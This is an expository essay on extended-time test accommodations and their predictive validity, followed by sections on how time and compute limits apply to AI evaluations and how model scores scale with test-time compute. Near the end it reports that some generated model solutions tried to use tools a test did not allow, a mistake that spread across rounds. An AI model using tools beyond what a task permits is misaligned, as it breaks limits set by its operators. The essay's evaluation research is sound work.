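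Comparing the same student's results on different occasions avoids some of these problems. Witmer, Barker and colleagues studied several years of school tests taken by 4,797 students, including 372 with disabilities who were eligible for extra time. In mathematics, 64 percent of the eligible students got their highest score when they took longer than usual, according to NCEO. Differences in ability between students can't explain this, but differences in effort might, because a student who tries harder one day may both take longer and score higher.

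### Is a differential boost necessary?

These measurements matter only if a differential boost is good evidence that a score with extra time means the same as one without. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) quotes an ideal for judging this, in which the accommodation would remove one obstacle for a particular person and leave that person in the same position as a typical candidate under standard conditions. Their scores would then mean the same thing.

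Extra time can meet this ideal without any differential boost. Imagine a test of 60 equally hard questions with a 30-minute limit. A typical candidate answers one question a minute, always correctly. A second candidate knows just as much but has a physical disability and enters answers with a slow switch, so each question takes two minutes. They score 30 and 15 with standard time and would score 60 and 30 with double time. The gains are 30 and 15, so D is −15. Yet the second candidate's 30 with double time means the same as the first candidate's 30 with standard time, because the extra time exactly offsets the slow switch.

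Sireci and colleagues argue that if students without disabilities also improve with extra time, the standard limit may be too strict for everyone. The score with extra time could then be the more accurate one, and the remedy would be to relax the limit for all students. Lovett (2025), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, likewise suggests considering this when extra time helps students in general, unless speed is one of the skills being tested.

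Someone who would require a differential boost can reply that the switch example assumes the disability exactly doubles the time per question, and that nobody knows this in practice. Without that knowledge, other candidates who would gain just as much can reasonably ask why only one person gets the extension. This is a good argument for demanding evidence of individual need, but D can't supply that evidence. In the example, an agency could get it by timing how long the candidate takes to enter answers with the switch.

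### Is it sufficient?

A differential boost can also appear when the accommodation invalidates the test. The National Research Council imagines a spelling test on which students may ask for a dictionary. Students still learning English improve, but native speakers do not, perhaps because they were too proud to ask or already spelled nearly every word correctly. This result satisfies even the strict interaction hypothesis, although the test no longer measures spelling.

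A larger differential boost (D) does not necessarily mean a better accommodation. Suppose a disability lowers one group's scores by 40 points, from 520 to 480, and time and a half corrects this exactly. Other students gain 10 points, so D is 30. Now suppose double time raises the first group to 545, while the others still gain only 10. D rises to 55, but the first group's scores are now 25 points too high.

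Defenders can easily answer the dictionary example. A dictionary changes the skill that a spelling test measures, so it fails Phillips's first question whatever the value of D. But this reply doesn't apply to double time, because both extensions leave the questions and the skill unchanged and differ only in how far they raise the score.

Witmer and Marinho compared three groups on the 15 NAEP questions: 500 students with disabilities who used extra time, 1,010 who were eligible but didn't use it, and 1,010 students without disabilities. They looked for questions that were unusually easier or harder for one group than for students of the same overall ability in another group. NCEO reports that they found only one, which slightly favored the students who used extra time.

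The result suggests that the questions measured much the same thing in all three groups. But the method compares students with similar overall results, so it can't detect whether extra time raised its users' scores too much by making every question easier by the same amount.

The National Research Council argues that researchers need information from outside the test, such as course grades or teachers' ratings, because neither a gain nor the pattern of answers shows how high a student's score should have been. Researchers can then check whether scores with and without extra time relate to that information in the same way.

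## Whether extended-time scores predict the same outcomes

Admission tests are a good place to look for such outside information, because universities record what happens to the people they admit. Researchers can compare students who got the same score, some with standard time and others with extra time, and see whether both groups later do equally well. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts a later outcome.

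Suppose students who score 500 with standard time earn an average first-year grade of 3.0. An admissions officer would then expect about 3.0 from anyone with a 500. If students who scored 500 with extra time average 2.8, the test overpredicts their grades by 0.2. If they average 3.2, it underpredicts them. Even if they average exactly 3.0, their grades might vary much more around that average, so a 500 would predict any one student's grade less accurately.

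### Medical students, law students and the SAT

In Margolis and Feinberg, Lovett describes the main studies. In 2015 Searcy and colleagues compared 76,262 medical students who had taken the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) with standard time and 449 who had taken it with extra time. The groups' average MCAT scores differed by only 0.05 standard deviations. Yet 17.9 percent of the extended-time group failed Step 1, the first part of the US medical licensing exam, on their first attempt, compared with 6 percent of the standard-time group. After four years, 32.8 percent of the extended-time group had not graduated, compared with 13.9 percent of the standard-time group. The differences remained when the researchers also took college grades into account.

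Failure rates can make a moderate difference look larger than it is. If Step 1 scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, these failure rates imply that the extended-time group scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower on average. Many students in that group took longer to graduate but did not drop out. After eight years, 11.6 percent of the extended-time group had no degree, compared with 3.5 percent of the other students.

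The results for law students are similar. In 2017 Sweeney and colleagues, working for the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, compared 880 law students who had extra time with 121,378 who had no accommodations. The two groups' LSAT scores were again 0.05 standard deviations apart, but the extended-time group's first-year grades were 0.43 standard deviations lower, which would put its average student at about the 33rd percentile of the other group. Predictions based on both LSAT scores and college grades were still too high for the extended-time group, by 3 to 4 points on a grade scale with a standard deviation of 10. For students who had accommodations other than extra time, they were about 1 point too low. Two earlier LSAC studies found similar results, and all three concluded that LSAT scores with and without extra time are not comparable.

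Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara (2002), in *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities*, found that SAT scores earned with extra time predicted first-year college grades less accurately than standard scores did. The extended-time scores overpredicted men's grades but not women's. Adding high school grades made the predictions accurate for men but too low for women. The sample was relatively small.

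The SAT has tended to underpredict women's grades in general, so an accurate prediction for women with extra time could mean that they earned slightly lower grades than other women with the same scores. Extra time might therefore have inflated scores for both sexes, even though the SAT did not overpredict these women's grades.

### Did the extra time inflate the scores?

Overprediction could occur because extra time added points that don't reflect ability. It could also occur because the students with extra time, unlike the others, had disabilities that affected their later results. A student with a learning disability may need longer to do the reading for every course, and a student with depression may miss weeks of classes.

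Two older studies included students with disabilities who had taken the standard SAT. Braun, Kaplan and Ragosta (1986), in *The Predictive Validity of the Scholastic Aptitude Test for Disabled Students*, obtained first-year grades for almost 1,000 students with disabilities who had extra time and more than 650 who took the standard test. Scores earned with extra time strongly tended to overpredict grades, except for students with impaired hearing, and the overprediction was largest for students with learning disabilities. Ragosta, Braun and Kaplan (1991), in *Performance and Persistence*, looked at overall grades at the same colleges and found slight overprediction for students with learning disabilities whether or not they had extra time. The first study seems to point to extra time as the cause, but extra time can't explain the overprediction the second study found among students who took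 the standard test.

By contrast, LSAT takers with other accommodations did slightly better than predicted, so disability in general doesn't seem to cause overprediction. But people who need large print or a place to stand mostly have different disabilities from people who need extra time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time either. According to the abstract of the 2017 study, which the forum user lsat4life quotes in *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*, college grades also overpredicted the extended-time group's results in law school. Extra time on the LSAT can't have raised those grades, though extra time on college exams might have.

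*Examination of Medical College Admission Test Scores and US Medical Licensing Examination*, a newer study of 488 medical students, also found a gap. Students with disabilities scored about 11 points lower on the licensing exam than other students with the same MCAT score. On Step 1, the gap was about 13 points for students with cognitive disabilities and 6 for those with other disabilities. Licensing scores rose with MCAT scores at a similar rate for students with and without disabilities, so the MCAT still helped distinguish stronger from weaker students with disabilities. The larger gap for students with cognitive disabilities fits either explanation, because they are the most likely to need extra time.

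Another possible cause is that some students lost their extra time after admission. Weiner and colleagues object that Searcy's team didn't know who had extra time on the licensing exam. A student who had it on the MCAT but not on Step 1 of that exam would probably do worse than predicted, even if the MCAT score was accurate. Failing would also delay graduation, because nearly all medical schools require students to pass the exam. Requests for accommodations on Step 1 are often refused. In *Race and Disability Characteristics and Accommodation Disparities on the USMLE Step 1*, 67 of 97 medical students who asked for accommodations received them, and only 52 percent of those with ADHD did.

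Law school exams raise the same problem. William Henderson explores the possibility that the LSAT predicts law school grades partly because both reward working quickly. Suppose two students reason equally well and both score 160 on the LSAT, one of them with extra time. On a four-essay law exam without extra time, the slower student finishes only three essays and gets a lower grade. The LSAT has overpredicted that student's grade, although it measured both students' reasoning correctly. Whether this is a fault of the LSAT or of the law exam depends on whether lawyers need to work that quickly.

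In an excerpt in TaxProf Blog's *Muller*, law professor Derek Muller asks why extra time helps people on the LSAT but doesn't necessarily lead to better results on law school exams. He suggests that the conditions of standardized tests may not match those of legal education.

A rough calculation suggests that inflated scores do not fully explain the result for law students. Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*, report score changes for people who took the LSAT twice. The most common change was a gain of 2 points for those who had accommodations both times, and 7 points for those who had them only the second time. Suppose the entire 5-point difference, about half a standard deviation, is inflation. If LSAT scores correlate with first-year grades at 0.4, those 5 points raise the predicted grade by 0.5 × 0.4,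 or 0.2 standard deviations, which is less than half of the 0.43 that Sweeney and colleagues found. Even a correlation of 0.6 would give only 0.3.

Although the calculation combines data from different years and people who switch to extra time are not a random sample, it shows why overprediction is a poor measure of score inflation. When a test predicts an outcome only moderately well, even a large error in the scores has a modest effect on the prediction, so a large gap in outcomes probably has other causes too.

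### A study that could separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different expectations about who will do worse than predicted:

| Explanation | Who should do worse than predicted |
|---|---|
| Extra time raised admission scores too much | People who had extra time on the admission test, even when later work has no time limit |
| Later exams gave too little time | People who needed extra time on later exams but didn't get it |
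| The disability affects later work in other ways | People with the disability, whether or not they had extra time on the admission test |

To separate the effects of disability and extra time, researchers would have to record both disability and time limits, on the admission test and afterwards. Lovett would like results for students with disabilities who had standard time and students without disabilities who had extra time, but calls this impractical. Gregg, Mather and colleagues (2002) argue in *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* that the only reliable comparison uses students who have extra time both on the SAT and in their first-year college courses. They add that researchers should account for students' course choices, since some departments grade more strictly, and look at graduation as well as first-year grades.

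Matching the time limits would remove one explanation, but if extra time inflated both the SAT score and the college grades, the prediction might still look accurate. A better study would also include outcomes that don't depend on a timed exam, such as research papers or supervisors' ratings of clinical work.

Random assignment would also help. An agency could give students approved for extra time an unscored section with 25, 50 or 100 percent more time, chosen at random, and follow their grades through college. The three groups would have similar disabilities and support. If the longest extension raised scores on the section but all three groups later earned the same grades, a given score would predict lower grades in the group with the longest extension than in the other two. Researchers could then look for the extension at which scores predict grades as they do for students not approved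 for extra time.

### Do the questions measure the same thing?

If scores mean the same thing in both groups, the questions should also work the same way in both. Witmer and Marinho tested this by searching the NAEP questions for any that were unusually easy or hard for one group, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. For example, a question with a long text at the end of a section might be unusually hard for slow readers under the standard limit but not with extra time.

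A second check uses factor analysis to test whether the same underlying abilities account for the answers of students with standard time and students with extended time. Lindstrom (2006), in *The Role of Extended Time on the SAT® Reasoning Test*, compared the two groups' SAT results. The questions reflected the underlying abilities equally strongly in both groups, and a correct answer required the same level of ability. Lindstrom concluded that there was no real evidence that the scores should be interpreted differently.

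This supports the view that extra time doesn't turn the SAT into a test of something else. But factor analysis, like Witmer and Marinho's method, can't detect a benefit that is equal on every question.

### The dispute over marked scores

Testing agencies used to "flag" extended-time scores by marking them on the score report as coming from a nonstandard sitting. Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, the main admission test for business schools, with extra time. He sued ETS, which ran the exam, over the flag. ETS settled in 2001 and agreed to stop flagging scores on the GMAT and several of its other exams. The College Board, which owned the SAT, agreed to help appoint an expert panel on flagging, according to Education Next's *Disabling the SAT*.

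In the report by Gregg and colleagues, four of the panel's six voting members recommended ending the flag. They argued that most students with learning disabilities have trouble reading quickly, and that the College Board did not consider the SAT a test of speed. The flag also revealed that a student had a disability, which discouraged some from asking for extra time. Robert Brennan, one of the panel's two psychometric specialists, was not among the four.

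The majority also used the predictive studies. On a standardized scale, the SAT overpredicted grades by 0.21 for men with learning disabilities who had extra time and by 0.22 for Black men, and the majority objected that only the first group's scores were flagged. This is a good argument that overprediction alone doesn't justify a flag. It doesn't show that extra time leaves the meaning of a score unchanged, because the two groups' results may have different causes, and the flag described a difference in testing conditions.

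The dispute was partly about the burden of proof. Under the professional standards of the time, scores should not be flagged when there was credible evidence that they were comparable. Without such evidence, information about the change in conditions should be provided if the law permitted it. The majority acknowledged that comparability "has not been fully studied" and that the results were mixed, but held that the predictive differences were too small and too hard to interpret to justify a flag. A skeptic could have read the same standards as requiring a flag until there was better evidence.

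The Los Angeles Times' *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted* (2002) reports that the College Board announced in July 2002 that it would stop flagging extended-time SAT scores. At the time, about 2 percent of the 2 million students who took the exam each year had accommodations, according to the article. Education Next reports that the College Board acted to avoid further litigation.

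LSAC kept its flags for longer. In its reports, it advised law schools to interpret the scores "with great sensitivity and flexibility" and left out the percentile rank, according to Blueprint Prep's *What California's Ruling on Accommodated LSATs Means*. LSAC said it had no data showing that scores earned with accommodations meant the same as standard ones. California sued in 2012, the US Justice Department joined the case, and LSAC settled in May 2014, as Dorf on Law's *The LSAC's Contempt for LSAT Takers with Disabilities* (2018) recounts. The settlement ended the flags for extra time.

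LSAC had in effect conceded, by leaving out the percentile, that its norms might not apply to people who worked under a different time limit. The settlement removed the warning but didn't resolve that doubt. Three years later, LSAC's own researchers still concluded that extended-time and standard-time scores were not comparable. The old form of report would suit an AI system that spent three days on an exam, since its developer could state the score and the conditions without a percentile. For people, the same practice disclosed a disability and could lead a law school to reject them.

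### Rising numbers

Extra time on the LSAT has since become much more common. According to Kelly and Morgan, test takers had accommodations on 6,092 of 132,034 tests (4.6 percent) in 2018–19 and on 27,660 of 173,341 (16 percent) in 2024–25. Almost all of these accommodations included extra time. LSAC approved about 99 percent of requests in the latest year, mostly for psychological disabilities and ADHD.

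In Education Next's *Disability Diagnoses*, an interviewee named Ney attributes the wider growth in accommodations to the end of the SAT flags in 2003. Removing the flag probably made students more willing to request accommodations. But the LSAT settlement also changed how LSAC handled requests, and the share it approved rose from 46 percent in 2012–13 to 79 percent in 2016–17. The end of the flags is therefore not the only possible cause.

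Muller lists extra time as one possible reason LSAT scores are rising, along with more repeat test takers and more canceled scores (TaxProf Blog, *Muller*, 2025). The average rose by 1.7 points from 2018–19 to 2024–25. If accommodations add 5 points to a test taker's score, as the results of repeat test takers suggest, an 11-percentage-point increase in their use would raise the average by about 0.6 points, roughly a third of the rise. Even if every added point corrected for a disability, the comparison group for an LSAT percentile would have changed.

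Universities report high numbers too. According to Fortune (2025), 21 percent of undergraduates at Harvard have accommodations, while 34 percent at Amherst and 38 percent at Stanford are registered as disabled. These figures don't show how many students have extra time. At Stanford, only 24 percent were receiving academic or housing accommodations that fall, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post (2025). AHEAD (2025), the association of disability staff in higher education, disputes claims that there are too many test accommodations and warns that such coverage may perpetuate stigma. In England, Ofqual withdrew its statistics for 2014 to 2024 because they overstated how many students received extra time.

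Recent research hasn't settled whether extended-time scores predict the same outcomes as standard-time scores. According to an article described by TaxProf Blog (2024), law schools with a larger share of accommodated students had lower first-time bar exam pass rates. But the data compare schools, so they don't show that the accommodated students were the ones who failed.

More students now receive extended time, which also makes it less certain that the older predictive studies still apply. Extended-time students made up about 0.6 percent of Searcy's sample and 0.7 percent of Sweeney's. If many of today's recipients have milder difficulties, the same extension may give them a larger advantage on the test, which would increase overprediction. But those difficulties may also interfere less with their later studies, which would reduce it.

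## What counts as time for an AI system

Extra time for a student is measured by the clock, so 50 percent extra on a two-hour exam means three hours in total. A report that an AI system exceeded the time limit could mean that it took longer by the clock, wrote a longer chain of reasoning, did more computation in total, submitted more answers or cost more money. A system can go far over a limit on one of these measures while staying well within the limits on the others.

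### Five quantities that a limit could restrict

Wall-clock time runs from the moment a system receives a question to the moment its complete answer is available, which can be later than its first word. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a system that produces "Let me think" after a tenth of a second and the answer ten seconds later. For scoring purposes, that system took about ten seconds.

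The number of tokens written in sequence is the length of the longest chain in which each token depends on those before it. A model can't write its thousandth token until it has the first 999, so adding machines doesn't shorten the chain. Suppose a system makes four separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each and then writes 2,000 tokens comparing them. The longest chain is 12,000 tokens, although the system wrote 42,000 in total.

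Total computation is the test-time compute a system uses across all its attempts, including those it discards. Total token count is a convenient substitute when comparing runs of the same model, but it can mislead when comparing different models because a larger model usually does more arithmetic per token.

The number of submissions is how many answers the system may hand in for grading, which can be far fewer than the number of attempts it makes. Suppose a model has an independent 20 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it submits five answers and gets credit when any of them is right, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If it makes five attempts but may submit only one answer, it reaches 67 percent only if it recognizes a correct answer whenever it has one, and it stays at 20 percent if it chooses at random.

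Cost in dollars is easy to add up, but it depends on the provider's prices as well as on the computation. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 300-question exam cost between $0.19 and $9.27, depending on the model, and the most accurate model got 91.7 percent right for $2.15. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, which tested models on home videos of children, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more reasoning tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro but cost less than a third as much per video.

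### The time a task takes a person

Reports on AI often mention another kind of time, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task. Some evaluators use this to measure the task's difficulty. They time people on many tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and plot the model's success rate against the human time. If the curve falls to 50 percent at four hours, they say the model has a "time horizon" of four hours.

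Those four hours are how long people take to do the task. The model might finish such a task in ten minutes or run for two days, so its time horizon doesn't show whether it would finish within four hours. The figure also depends on whom the evaluators time, since an expert who knows the software may need one hour for a job that takes a newcomer four.

A three-hour exam with 120 questions allows an average of 90 seconds for each, so its total time limit doesn't measure how difficult its questions are. Passing it shows that a model can do many short tasks, but is much weaker evidence that it could do a single piece of work that takes a person three hours.

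### Three thought experiments

In the earlier example, a model writes 540,000 tokens in three hours. Suppose the tokens form a single chain and the model submits one set of answers. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, the run costs $5.40. The table shows what happens if the model runs on hardware ten times as fast, if 64 copies work at once and the system picks the best answers, or if the operators pause the model overnight for 12 hours. It leaves out the small extra effort of choosing among the 64 copies' answers.

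| Run | Wall-clock time | Longest chain | Total tokens | Submissions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 hours | 540,000 | 540,000 | 1 | $5.40 |
| Faster hardware | 18 minutes | 540,000 | 540,000 | 1 | Depends on the hardware's price |
| 64 copies | 3 hours | 540,000 | 34.6 million | 1 | $346 |
| Overnight pause | 15 hours | 540,000 | 540,000 | 1 | $5.40 |

Faster hardware changes the wall-clock time and perhaps the price, but not the model's ability. On a test with a real deadline, such as treating a simulated stroke, faster hardware could still raise the score, but the score would then measure the model and its hardware together.

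Running 64 copies of a model multiplies the total computation by 64 but leaves each copy's ability unchanged. Whether the whole system is more able depends on who picks the answer. Suppose each copy has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem. If the copies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy is right is 96 percent. In practice the chance would be lower, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator who uses the answer key to find a correct answer has in effect allowed 64 submissions. If the system finds it without help, it has a real ability to recognize good answers, which a single run may lack.

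Extra time doesn't give a student anything comparable. The closest equivalent would be 64 identical students who work in separate rooms and then agree on one paper to hand in.

If the operators save the model's state overnight and restore it in the morning, the model continues from the same token, so the pause only adds 12 hours to the wall-clock time. The same break would give a student a real advantage, because the student could rest and keep thinking about the problems. An AI system that took three days over an exam may have reasoned for all three days, or for three hours and spent the rest waiting for a free machine.

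### Separating the model from its hardware

A person's response time reflects deliberation, effort and a choice between speed and accuracy, which Jo and Wilson think an AI system's hardware-dependent delays usually don't. They make a partial exception for systems that can reason for longer on harder tasks. For these, they adapt the log-normal model that psychometricians use for human response times:

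log T_ij = τ_i + φ_i ζ_j + β Z_ij + ε_ij

- T_ij is what model j spends on question i, measured in seconds, reasoning tokens or arithmetic operations.
- τ_i (tau) is how much effort the question tends to draw out of models in general.
- ζ_j (zeta) is the model's "deliberation propensity", or how freely it spends computation on all questions.
- φ_i (phi) is how strongly spending on this question depends on that propensity.
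- Z_ij stands for the conditions of the run, such as the hardware, the server load and the settings for generating text, and β (beta) gives the weight of each.
- ε_ij (epsilon) is random variation, whose size can differ between questions.

Suppose models typically take 60 seconds on a question, and φ is 1. A model with a ζ of 0.5 takes 60 × e^0.5, or about 99 seconds. On hardware ten times as fast, β Z falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, and the time drops to 9.9 seconds. ζ and τ stay the same, as they should, because the model reasons in the same way. If T is measured in tokens instead of seconds, the hardware should make almost no difference.

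In the human model, a person's speed has a minus sign because faster people take less time. Here ζ has a plus sign and measures how much computation a system uses, so a high value isn't necessarily good. Jo and Wilson suggest using the model to find systems that use more computation than they need. To do that, an evaluator also has to record whether the answers are right, since the equation has no term for correctness. The evaluator must also run different models on the same hardware or one model on several kinds. If each model runs only on its own developer's machines, the evaluator can't separate ζ from the effect of the hardware.

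### When the deadline is real

Zhang starts from situations where wall-clock time matters, such as spoken conversation, and proposes that evaluators declare both a deadline and a limit on resources. A system's score is then its average "on-time quality", in which an answer counts for its full quality if it arrives by the deadline and for nothing if later. Zhang also allows evaluators to grade whatever the system has delivered by the deadline, which is how most human exams work.

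The response time is at least as long as the longest chain of steps that must run in order, and at least as long as the total work divided by the machines' capacity. In the example with 64 copies, each chain takes three hours and the total work is 192 machine-hours. With 64 machines the run takes three hours, and with 16 it takes at least 12. A thousand machines would still need three hours, because each step in a chain has to wait for the one before it.

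The order in which information arrives can also cause delays. In one of Zhang's examples, a sports report reaches the system in four parts, ending at 4 seconds, and the system must say how many points Dallas scored in the first quarter. Counting takes a quarter of a second for each part, and writing the answer takes another quarter of a second. If the question comes before the report, the system counts as it reads and answers at 4.25 seconds. If the question comes last, the system does the same amount of work but starts counting at 4 seconds and answers at 5.25, missing a deadline of 4.5.

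For spoken input, Zhang would therefore record separately when the speaker stops, when the system detects this and when the transcript is ready. The system can keep computing while the speaker pauses, unlike during the overnight pause above. These distinctions would matter on a listening test or a simulated patient interview, and much less on a written exam where the whole paper is available from the start. Zhang's numbers are illustrations rather than measurements. On a power test, a deadline in seconds would also bring back the problem Jo and Wilson describe, because a better server could raise the score.

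### Do the same problems take people and models longest?

Counting tokens avoids the hardware problem, but it is useful for comparisons with people only if token counts are related to human thinking time. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, simple arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles that require working out a rule for changing colored grids took the most.

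Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report correlations between human response times and the number of tokens the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, and one very easy and one very hard type can produce most of such a correlation.

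People also take longer on some questions because there is more to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) removed this effect statistically. In the study, 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. The form of these questions doesn't show how hard they are, so a model can't have just learned to write more when a question looks difficult. Across 160 questions and seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations between tokens and human times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

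The best of the seven models accounted for about 35 percent of the explainable variation in how long people took. People and models also tended to make mistakes on the same questions. When at least three-quarters of the models chose correctly, 84.6 percent of people did too, compared with 48.7 percent when at least three-quarters of the models were wrong.

The parallel also holds for judgment tasks. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, had people and three models decide which of two social media posts was more likely to break a policy. Across nearly 30,000 pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's tokens was associated with about one more second of human decision time. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took 4.5 seconds longer and all three models used more tokens.

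Other results are weaker. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that the length of models' reasoning had a correlation of at most 0.25 with human response time, and up to 0.50 with how uncertain people were about the answer. The length of a model's reasoning may therefore be a better sign of how open to dispute a question is than of how long people take to answer it.

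### What the correlations leave open

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang summarize three objections to the 2025 study. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and that the model wrote at length about 2 + 2, which suggests that some of the text is habit. Yueqing Hu had argued earlier that the written reasoning may help a model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. Dujmović compared people and models to birds and cars, whose behavior can match even though they work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation needs explaining whether or not the mechanisms are alike.

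Hu and Wang then tested two models at three effort settings. The correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the setting. But the setting only modestly changed how much the models wrote, and made almost no difference in arithmetic, so we can learn little from the experiment about models that reason for far longer. Training seems to matter more than the setting. In earlier work by Hu and colleagues, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34 in models that had learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models.

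For exam scores, the more serious objection is that long attempts may end differently for people and models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the 2025 data, including thousands of human attempts at 400 of the colored-grid puzzles. Across puzzles, model and human durations correlated at only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted roughly a quarter longer than their failed ones, while for models the failed attempts were longer by about the same proportion. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that models' correct solutions to mathematics problems were shorter on average than their incorrect ones.

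Wang explains this by suggesting that some people give up early on a puzzle when they see little hope of progress, whereas models tend to keep writing. The evidence is limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that solved it and models that didn't. On a set of questions about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed them separately. More thinking doesn't always help people either. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) looked at tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse, and on three of them models also did worse when they reasoned first, by up to 36.3 percentage points.

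### Why an hour has no fixed number of tokens

Of the five quantities, the number of tokens written in sequence is the closest match to what a human time limit restricts. A person follows roughly one line of reasoning at a time, can't make 64 attempts in parallel, and hands in one paper. The nearest equivalent for a model is a single run with a cap on reasoning length and one submission. The resemblance is loose, because brains and language models both process a great deal in parallel at each step, and nobody knows how a token compares with a step of human thought.

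The correlations can't be used to convert tokens into seconds, because a model that wrote ten times as many tokens on every question would have exactly the same correlation with human times. A rate can be calculated from Davidson's averages, but it differs for each of the three models. People took an average of 15.1 seconds per pair of posts, while o3 used an average of 303 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro 898 and Grok 4 about 1,600. That is 20, 59 and 106 tokens per second of human time, respectively. At those rates, a three-hour exam would correspond to about 217,000 tokens for o3 and 1.14 million for Grok 4.

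The rate also changes with the question. When neither post stood out for its language, people took an extra 4.5 seconds, about 40 percent of their median time. The models used extra tokens equal to about 60 percent of the median for Gemini, 100 percent for o3 and 280 percent for Grok. Settings matter as well. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low multiplied its cost by nearly 30, and raising it to medium multiplied the cost by about 100.

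Comparing time or money directly doesn't produce a single rate either. In the autism study, human raters took 5 to 10 minutes per video and cost $5 to $10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest model, took about a minute and cost about 11 cents. The human raters therefore took 5 to 10 times as long but cost 44 to 88 times as much.

Even a rate for one model, one setting and one set of questions would match only average durations. It wouldn't show whether the extra tokens raise a model's score as much as the extra minutes raise a person's. Wang proposes an experiment that could measure the effect of extra tokens by randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same question and comparing how often each budget leads to a correct answer.

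## How AI scores change with more computation

Researchers can measure the effect of extra computation on a model more cleanly than the effect of extra time on a person. They can run the same model on the same questions at low and then high effort, and no memory carries over from the first run. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly found that scores rise with more computation, but some models gained far more than others, and a few did worse.

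### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A system can use extra computation for longer reasoning or for more attempts. Longer reasoning helps only while the model is still making progress. It is also limited by the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. To continue beyond that limit, the system has to replace earlier work with a summary, which may leave out something important.

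Separate attempts at the same problem help when a model finds a good approach only some of the time, but not when it never solves the problem. If the system may submit only one answer, it also has to pick a correct one from its attempts.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute studied both methods in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual budgets. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on expert-level mathematics, specialist questions from many fields and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Other benchmarks showed smaller gains. Splitting the budget among several attempts worked best on plain questions and worst on tasks that involve changing files or programs, probably because each new attempt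 has to redo the earlier work.

The models could submit up to 999 answers per task. In one condition, they were told whether each answer was right and stopped at the first correct one. Ordinary exams don't give candidates that help, so those scores measure what a model can do with a perfect checker.

### Recognizing a correct answer

Without a checker, a system has to judge its own attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can affect scores on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 13.0 percentage points higher when it has five attempts at each task and only one needs to succeed than when it has a single attempt. For Fable 5.1, the difference is 20.9 points. On an exam that allows one submission, neither model would gain these points unless it could tell which attempt had succeeded.

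In the main experiments, two small open models each wrote 128 solutions to every problem, scored their own solutions, and submitted the one with the highest score. Repeating the scoring improved accuracy at first, then made no further difference. Even with the researchers' improved method, accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. For the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, accuracy leveled off about 9 points below the corresponding share.

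To find out why, the researchers divided the scoring errors into two parts. Take one correct and one incorrect solution, and let p be the chance that the model scores the incorrect one at least as high. Then:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias, which is large when the model consistently scores the wrong solution higher. The second is the variance, which is large when the solution it scores higher keeps changing. Suppose a wrong solution contains a convincing mistake, so it gets a higher average score than the correct one and wins 70 percent of single comparisons. The error is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. If the model scores both solutions many times and averages the results, the wrong one wins almost every time. The variance falls to nearly 0, but the squared bias rises to nearly 1.

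More scoring therefore corrects occasional misjudgments but not the mistakes a model usually makes. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that as computation grows, bias makes up 91 to 99 percent of the remaining ranking error. A preliminary experiment suggests that using a different model for scoring can reduce this bias.

Generating extra candidate solutions can lower accuracy. In another method, a model repeatedly combines earlier solutions into new ones. Increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 128 used about 16 times as much computation but lowered accuracy on programming problems by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8 percent of the first 128 solutions tried to use tools that the test didn't allow. The model kept copying this mistake, and by the last round it appeared in 40 percent of the solutions. Keeping only the better-scoring half after each round reversed the decline in accuracy.

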